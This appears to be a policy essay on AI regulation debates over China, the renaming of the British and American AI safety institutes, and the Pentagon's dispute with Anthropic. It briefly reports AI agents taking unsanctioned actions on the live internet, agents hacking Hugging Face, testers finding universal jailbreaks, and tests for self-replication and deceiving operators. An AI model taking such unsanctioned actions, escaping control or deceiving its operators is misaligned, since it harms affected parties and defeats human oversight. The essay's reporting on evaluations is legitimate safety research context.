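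Supporters of an override tried again that autumn. On 18 November Trump called for one federal standard and warned that China would otherwise catch up easily. House leaders tried to add an override to the annual defense bill but gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that an override would take an act of Congress. The White House published recommendations for such an act in March 2026, but Congress had not passed one by September.

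### Whether the premises hold

The argument that competition with China is a reason not to regulate AI assumes that rules slow American developers, that Chinese developers face no similar delay, and that a lost lead cannot be regained. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri tests similar assumptions. He calls the policy based on them the "Regulation Sacrifice", a bet that a country can win the race first and deal with the dangers afterwards.

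Counting bills overstates the burden on American companies. By October 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) was warning of more than 1,100 state AI bills introduced that year. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 adopted measures, and few of those concerned the training of frontier models. OpenAI's request for relief named only one state measure on frontier models, California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024.

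Abiri goes further and argues that good rules help innovation. He cites a pilot of a federal framework for managing AI risks, in which 67% of participants said the framework streamlined their work, and a study in which financial technology firms raised about 15% more money after entering a regulatory sandbox. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because the framework is voluntary and a sandbox, which OpenAI had itself requested, lets companies try out products under supervision and often under relaxed rules. Neither finding shows how binding rules on frontier models would affect innovation.

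OpenAI's claim about copyright has been partly tested. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use but that its library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and remained one of the leading developers. Having to pay for data did not end the race, but nobody yet knows what would happen if the courts forbade training on copyrighted books altogether.

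Chinese developers do face rules. Under measures China adopted in July 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public must file their algorithms with the government, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Regulators had dropped a stricter draft that would have required a license for every service, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, cited by Abiri, calls the Chinese approach "strategically lenient". Because the rules cover what companies offer to the public, they delay release much more than training. American chip controls probably slow Chinese training more, but the US government has applied them inconsistently. In April 2025 the administration began requiring licenses to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, as Anthropic had asked, and in July it promised to grant them.

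Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that China must "occupy the high ground" in AI, and his officials have described it as a contest between great powers. When Washington relaxes its rules, officials in Beijing have another reason to relax theirs, and vice versa. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation". He argues that even the winner would be less safe, because weak rules make cyberattacks and deception easier in the near term, later give small groups access to help with biological weapons, and eventually leave governments with AI they cannot control.

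Abiri points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a country can catch up that fast, it can also recover from falling behind. But the figure also partly supports the companies' case, because a short delay matters more when the lead is small. A lead could still become permanent if AI systems began improving themselves quickly. Aschenbrenner made that argument in 2024, but the companies' submissions did not rely on it, and such rapid self-improvement would carry a much higher risk of losing control of the AI.

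Two of the three premises are therefore doubtful when the rule is a published safety plan or a required test. Abiri defends regulation partly by arguing that well-designed rules slow development very little, but that argument does not apply to a halt, which is meant to slow it. Someone could accept everything he writes about innovation and still think that a unilateral halt would give China the lead. For a halt, the first premise is true by definition and the second is true unless China halts too, so the remaining dispute is whether a lost lead can be regained.

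Abiri also makes the companies look more alike than they were. He quotes Anthropic as urging the government to eliminate "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", but leaves out the next words, "at the federal agencies". Anthropic was asking the government to adopt AI faster in its own offices.

### Who gains from the argument

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces talk of an AI arms race with China to the mid-2010s. Industry lobbyists used it against a federal data protection law and antitrust bills in 2022, neither of which had much to do with frontier AI. More recently, by the institute's account, the same talk has helped companies win subsidies, public investment and export controls, and has made them look too strategically important to fail. The institute also describes officials with ties to the industry, such as Jacob Helberg, the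 USCC commissioner who said China was racing toward AGI. Helberg worked for the defense software company Palantir and co-founded a forum that brings technology investors and lawmakers together to counter China.

Meta put more than $85 million into the American Edge Project, whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favor regulating AI change their tone when he brings up China.

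That shows the argument is convenient for the companies, which doesn't make it false. The institute itself notes that the race has hurt some of them. Nvidia and Oracle lost potential markets to export controls, so the industry does not always get what it asks for.

The companies' best argument is that the federal government should write the rules instead of the states. A state legislature has no access to classified intelligence on weapons or foreign espionage, and it has little reason to consider how its laws affect the balance with China. A federal office can use that intelligence and take that balance into account. OpenAI's proposal would have given developers one point of contact in Washington, with access to classified threat information. A start-up would also find 50 sets of rules harder to manage than OpenAI would. These are good reasons for federal rules, but they give little support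 to a moratorium that removed state rules without replacing them. The offer of voluntary testing did not fill the gap, since a company could decline to take part.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI czar, thought federal rules could be just as harmful. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal, which he attributed to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for a body that would test and approve models before release. Freedom Bunker reports that he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait in line for their licenses. He said that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products and that "China's gonna win if we do this". He also predicted "pure regulatory capture", in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to Freedom Bunker, the worry is that an expensive process could keep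 smaller companies out and protect the largest. Anthropic answers by pointing to exemptions for smaller developers in bills it has supported.

How much a review would delay a developer depends on its length and on what the developer may do in the meantime. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and each review takes two months. If it needs approval only for release, customers get each model two months late, but the company can train the next one while it waits and still finishes four in two years. If it needs approval before it starts training, each model takes eight months and it finishes only three. Sacks was objecting to approval before release, which delays sales more than research, though delayed sales do leave less money for the next model. A review that took years, as he feared, could certainly end the United States' lead, but a review of a few weeks would be unlikely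 to.

Sacks had also defended selling H20 chips to China, arguing that a ban would leave the Chinese market to Huawei. That position can be reconciled with his warning about approvals, but it means he was willing to let Chinese developers benefit somewhat for the sake of American sales.

### What changed in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the voluntary half of its 2025 offer, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to an August report carried by the radio station WDEZ, Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted their use for cybersecurity. The companies behind the closed models had chosen those restrictions themselves, but supporters of open models could still read the episode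 as proof that American restrictions help China.

OpenAI's new position contradicts its old one on whether rules should be binding, but not on who should make them. A mandatory national standard is compatible with overriding state laws, and it may make an override easier to pass, since Congress would be replacing state rules rather than only removing them.

The other companies also kept talking about China. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again as Zuckerberg media blitz emphasizes* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a long essay in August 2026 that American developers were at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals, including in training data, and that policy should reduce the barriers they face. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* reports that he also warned of "government tyranny"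 over AI. That month, Microsoft (2026) published a letter defending open-weight models as the basis of American AI leadership.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, increasingly cited China when asking for government protection. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reports that both had lobbied Washington for help against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. Both had accused Chinese companies of doing this. Anthropic had already called chip controls essential to national security in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), and in July 2025 it asked for strict export controls together with transparency standards for developers.

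AI developers redirected the China argument more than they dropped it, and they had begun doing so before 2026. OpenAI stopped using China as a reason to keep federal safety rules voluntary, while Meta and Sacks went on using it against restrictions at home. Export controls and protection from distillation are easier requests for OpenAI and Anthropic to make, since most of the burden falls on Chinese developers and American chipmakers. Mandatory safety rules place some burden on the two companies themselves, but they allow training to continue, so a company can support them and still argue that a halt would let China win.

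## The 2025 renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

In offering voluntary testing in 2025, OpenAI assumed that somebody in the government could do the tests. Britain and the United States had each announced an AI Safety Institute for this purpose in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. By the summer of 2025, both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. Their staff were among the few officials anywhere whose job included finding out whether people might lose control of AI, and the case for a halt depends heavily on evidence of that danger.

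The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute's scientists would study how criminals or hostile states could misuse a model, how easily people could get around its safeguards, and what harm it might do to society, for example through biased outputs. They would also test for loss of control by checking whether a system could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene. The institute was not a regulator, would not certify any model as safe, and took no responsibility for release decisions.

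The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. In May 2024 the department gave the institute two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science.

### The Paris summit

France hosted the third summit in the series, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025. The American delegation included no one from the AI Safety Institute. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting on 11 February that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. British officials said the declaration was too vague about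 global governance and did too little about national security.

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced his institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. The decision probably came before the speech, even though it looked like a concession to Vance. Ministers can hardly have arranged a new team with the Home Office in three days, and they had known since November that they would be working with the Trump administration.

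### What each government changed

| | Britain, 14 February 2025 | United States, 3 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **New name** | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| **Founding aim** | "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" | "advance the science of AI safety" |
| **Revised aim** | Study "serious AI risks with security implications" | Be "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing |
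| **Added** | A criminal misuse team; a leading role in testing models from any country | Assessments of rivals' AI and of international competition; opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation |
| **Dropped** | Work on bias | "Safety" in the name and stated aims |
| **Kept** | Tests for misuse and loss of control | Voluntary agreements with developers; tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |

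Kyle presented the British change as a clarification. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", and in a statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the name reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". That is mostly true, but the 2023 plans included tests for biased outputs and discrimination. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a House of Commons committee that other programs in his department would deal with bias. He also ruled out work on freedom of speech, which had not been one of the original test areas.

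Britain still counted loss of control among the risks. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle talked mostly about crime and weapons, but he said the scientists also wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". In his letter to the committee, he warned that some risks might come "from the models themselves".

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, made a sharper break. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet he made national security the main reason for the center's tests, which would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control does not appear in the center's six duties. The words "such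 as" allow for other risks, but "demonstrable" makes loss of control harder to include, since nobody can demonstrate losing control of a superintelligence before one exists.

Lutnick told the center to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", but only in the AI systems of America's adversaries. An American model that deceived its operators would be just as much of a control problem. The center's duties also include guarding against foreign regulation of American technology, which Vance had complained about in Paris.

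In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan still proposed research into how AI systems work internally and how to keep them under control. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the research in collaboration with the center.

### The British institute's work since

The British institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists four headline findings, all about model capabilities in fields such as hacking, software and biology. Models succeeded at around 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 9% in 2023. The length of some cyber tasks they could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. Safeguards had also improved, with the time the institute's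 testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rising from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

The report covered loss of control, though not among its headline findings. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the testers saw early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model behaved harmfully of its own accord.

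Other 2025 projects dealt with control more directly. In April the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. In July it announced the Alignment Project, which offered £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

The AI Security Institute also kept part of its earlier work on harm to society. It features a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people, alongside a comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. In that comparison, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Because the best closed models are American, the gap also roughly measures the American lead on cyber tasks.

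In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 14%. The rate comes from tests, so it does not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Still, eight months earlier the institute had seen signs of autonomy only in controlled experiments.

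On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, who asked it to publish the letter. The institute was highly uncertain but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The institute also thought that recursive self-improvement without human involvement had become a much closer prospect in recent months.

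Most of the British institute's headline findings in 2025 concerned misuse, but its most serious warning to the government in 2026 was about loss of control. Its current mission, to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", covers both.

### The American center's work since

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the American center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to let it test models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements. Developers often gave the testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the center's core work of testing for cyber,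 biological and chemical risks had remained largely the same.

The attention to China was new. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that found them less capable than the best American ones and much easier to misuse. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the center and again left out loss of control. Two of the five were about getting people to adopt American AI, at home and abroad. The others were tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries.

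Much of the center's other visible work also concerned misuse. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI produced with the center to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. NIST's partner consortium, which had grown to about 280 organizations, dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that one of its six new task groups covers bias in generative AI, so the Americans kept a subject that the British institute had given up.

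The center's political position was much weaker than its access to models. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. In June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out an executive order that created separate testing run by the National Security Agency. Those officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had pushed for security to play a bigger part in evaluations. The center continued to test models internally.

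In October the White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the center still had no permanent director. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

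By then it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers AI in general, not just the superintelligence that campaigners want to prohibit. Under the new name, the center does have guidance listed by NIST on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI, a subject closer to loss of control than any of Lutnick's six duties.

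### What the change did to the case for a halt

Critics see the renaming as a change of purpose. The AI Now Institute, in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, took the British institute's partnership with defense scientists as a sign that the government was turning toward military and national security uses of frontier AI. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, described the American renaming as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

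This criticism matters to the case for a halt. Governments and developers can deal with misuse or a Chinese backdoor by restricting models while training continues, but evidence that developers may be unable to control their next model is a reason not to train it. An office that stops looking for such evidence will rarely have grounds to recommend a halt. On this view, the renaming weakened the government bodies most likely to argue for a halt, though neither ever had the power to impose one.

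Defenders reply that a security mandate helped keep the same tests going. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the American center as continuing the institute's core mission, with support from both parties. Security also brings practical advantages. The British government had argued in 2023 that some of these tests require such sensitive knowledge that only governments could run them.

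The British record mostly supports the defenders. A government reorganization in July 2026 moved the institute into the Cabinet Office, at the center of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). In September its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). It is hard to tell how much the word "security" contributed to either change.

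Its access to models still depends on the companies. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cites a September report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The government answered that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

Some people who want to prohibit superintelligence now see the institute as an ally. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed making it the regulator that enforces a ban. Burnham has not gone that far. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for human control of AI, openness about its risks and independent checks on developers, but not for a halt to training; the institute is to publish details of new international standards.

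The American record counts more against the defenders' argument. The center had access to unreleased models and kept publishing for about a year under the name Lutnick gave it. Then models such as Anthropic's Mythos became capable of carrying out cyberattacks, and security officials wanted more control over the testing. The center's mandate, which was supposed to protect it, gave them a reason to take over its work.

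Some observers told the Associated Press that moving the center closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Its staff could also warn him privately that a model was too dangerous to train. But Congress and outside scientists would have no way to check such a warning and might never hear of it if he ignored it.

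## Pentagon contracts with AI developers and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was buying frontier models while the Commerce Department's center was testing them. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI (CDAO, 2025). These contracts gave parts of the military a direct interest in frontier AI, which could create a constituency against a halt, much as a state-run AGI project would.

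### What the Pentagon bought

The companies signed prototype other transaction agreements, flexible contracts that, as The Decoder explains, fall outside the standard federal purchasing rules. They had two years to work out military uses for their models, whereas in an ordinary procurement the Pentagon specifies what it wants and companies compete to build it. The Pentagon wanted AI agents that could take on parts of its work. According to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*, these agents would read classified data and make recommendations inside software the military already had, such as Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence and targeting. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon did not say which missions the money would support.

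The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which the news site got by suing the government. Under all four agreements, the companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models, briefings on how well those models perform and projections of where frontier AI is heading. In return they may receive data for testing models on military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. They also comment on those plans, and so advise the Pentagon on how to use their own products.

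The developers also agreed to do "risk forecasting", warning the Pentagon about dangers in their next models so that it could avoid strategic surprise. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that such forecasts have offered little evidence so far. She thinks the companies stress a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks because doing so serves their interests. Companies that sell models do have a conflict of interest, since they benefit from describing the next one as indispensable. But a developer could also use the briefings to tell generals that it doesn't know how to control its next model, even though that is unlikely to help sales.

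### From an office portal to classified networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon has cleared all three for sensitive but unclassified information. ChatGPT's announced uses were planning, policy, logistics and administration, much of which is office work.

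Anthropic's model Claude was on the classified networks where the military plans and runs operations before most of its rivals were. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the military accessed Claude largely through Maven and used it in the war with Iran and in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight other companies would put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) lists them as Google, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. That week hundreds of Google employees had asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, because they would have no way of knowing whether the military was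 using their models to do harm.

OpenAI had signed first, in February. Its amended contract lets the company place engineers with the military, including at the commands that run operations. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that another version of the contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this version was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the wording. A government lawyer told The Intercept that it was the signed version, then withdrew the statement hours later.

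### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

Officials had planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of why that failed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on the use of Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The restrictions were only contractual, as Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it. Anthropic's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in force.

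Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with killing. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* gives his example, surveillance based on data sets that anyone can buy.

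The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was about who would set the limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he told Amodei that his concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX ratings that the USCC had wanted for AI, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

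Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly completed its classified deal the same day.

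Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two laws and two courts

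Anthropic sued in San Francisco over a 2010 procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252). Challenges under a 2018 supply chain security law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to litigate there as well.

| 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Blocked the designation under the 2010 law, and the wider ban, while the case went on |
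| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Struck down the designation under the 2010 law and the wider ban |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

Michael had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He complained that the company had wanted a role in approving operations, had questioned one use of Claude in the field, and had grown hostile in the press.

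Most of the government's case failed in federal court in San Francisco. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it cannot access or alter a model once the military has installed it. The government's claim about Anthropic approving operations stemmed from the company's offer to let the Pentagon call and ask for exceptions to its two limits. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair procedure. She also found that the 2010 law did not apply, because it concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and in her view a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on its terms. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from another company.

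The D.C. Circuit gave the government more deference. In April it refused to suspend the designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed one company's finances against having judges manage how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict".

The September ruling depended on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers anyone who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that opposes the ruling, the majority took "manipulate" to mean only arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. Neither word required bad intent, so a contract that ruled out two uses was enough for the law to apply. Judge Karen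 LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with people who deceive, and that under the majority's reading any contractor would count as a risk if it enforced a limit the Pentagon found unreasonable.

Henderson's reading fits the list better, since people carry out sabotage and malicious tampering in secret, while Anthropic put its limits in the contract. But the majority's reading makes practical sense, because a supplier's good intentions don't help a commander who loses a tool in the middle of an operation.

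On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens America's advantage in AI. The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that he thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

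A think tank aligned with Trump sided with the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier AI poses to the world, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). Campaigners use similar warnings to argue for a halt, but the think tank used them to argue that the military should decide which companies supply it with AI.

### Who should set the limits

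The best policy argument for the Pentagon is about who controls the use of force, and has little to do with sabotage. Congress and elected leaders decide how the United States uses force, and soldiers answer to them, while a company answers to its owners. If each of eight suppliers added its own exclusions, an officer would have to know which model was in use and what its maker allowed. Michael made a version of this argument about contractors in a 20 November interview, reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said weapons makers are the Pentagon's supply chain, so a model they can't use for weapons is a risk to it. He described Anthropic's terms as ruling out "weapons development" and battlefield management, which is much broader than the two exclusions in the court record.

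Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. Aircraft makers tell air forces how fast and how heavily loaded a plane can fly, and nobody calls this a veto over operations. This argument works well for autonomous weapons, where Amodei's objection was mostly about reliability, but less well for surveillance, where his main worry was that the law permits too much. Many people would agree with him about the law, but changing it is normally up to Congress.

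The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but it does not justify the requirement Hegseth announced that contractors stop using Claude even for unrelated work. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers conceded in court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon.

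Other companies have also obtained limits. OpenAI says its contract rules out domestic mass surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. In a leaked memo, Amodei called that contract "80% safety theater". Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites a person familiar with another company's agreement, who said it requires human oversight when AI acts with some autonomy. If these limits are binding, the Pentagon was less opposed to restrictions than Hegseth's memo suggests, and retaliation is a more plausible explanation for its treatment of Anthropic. Anthropic was right to want firmer wording if the limits are not binding.

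### Whether the contracts create a constituency against a halt

Weapons programs are hard to cancel partly because various groups have a stake in keeping them. A fighter jet has an office that exists to manage it, pilots trained on it, suppliers in many states, and members of Congress who want to keep the jobs. Military contracts might protect frontier AI in the same way.

The developers don't depend on this money. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualized revenue in 2025 at more than $20 billion. The $200 million ceiling is about 1% of that, or 0.5% a year if the Pentagon spread it evenly over two years. The newer agreements could be larger, but the Pentagon hasn't said what it is paying. Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Yet Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in its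 public share sale on 19 November. That is about 400 times the ceiling of its 2025 award. A developer that opposes a halt has much bigger commercial reasons for doing so than these contracts.

The military's dependence on the developers may matter more, but a halt in training would leave the military with the models it already has. According to the court record in San Francisco, an installed Claude model is static. It does not degrade by itself, and Anthropic can replace it only by training a new one. Immediately after a halt in training, GenAI.mil would work as it had before. Each group's losses would depend on whether the government only halted training or also withdrew the models in service.

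| Possible defenders | Loss from a halt in training | Further loss if the government withdrew deployed models |
|---|---|---|
| Program offices | New models to test and distribute, and a reason for larger budgets | The service they exist to provide |
| Military users | Future improvements | Tools for office work, intelligence and targeting |
| Integrators and cloud companies | Some growth in demand | Income from running AI on military systems |
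| Legislators | Some data center construction at home | Perhaps some local contract work |
| Former officials in company posts | Part of the value of any shares they hold | The military business they help to win |

Program offices are the most likely opponents of a halt. In September 2026 Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, because that model might not have "kept up with the frontier" and soldiers would have been worse off. Someone who thinks this way would object to a halt even if every existing tool kept working. Because Michael's concern is having the best model available, his objection would be much stronger to a halt in America alone than to a worldwide halt, under which nobody could train a better model and existing ones would stay at the frontier.

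In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, since GenAI.mil could not reach an email inbox or let people build agents. The Pentagon could add those features using the models it already has, so many users might not notice a halt in frontier AI development for years.

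Integrators such as Palantir earn money by connecting whichever model the customer wants, and they would still have many models to connect during a halt. Cloud companies would lose more because they also sell computing power for training, though most of that business is commercial.

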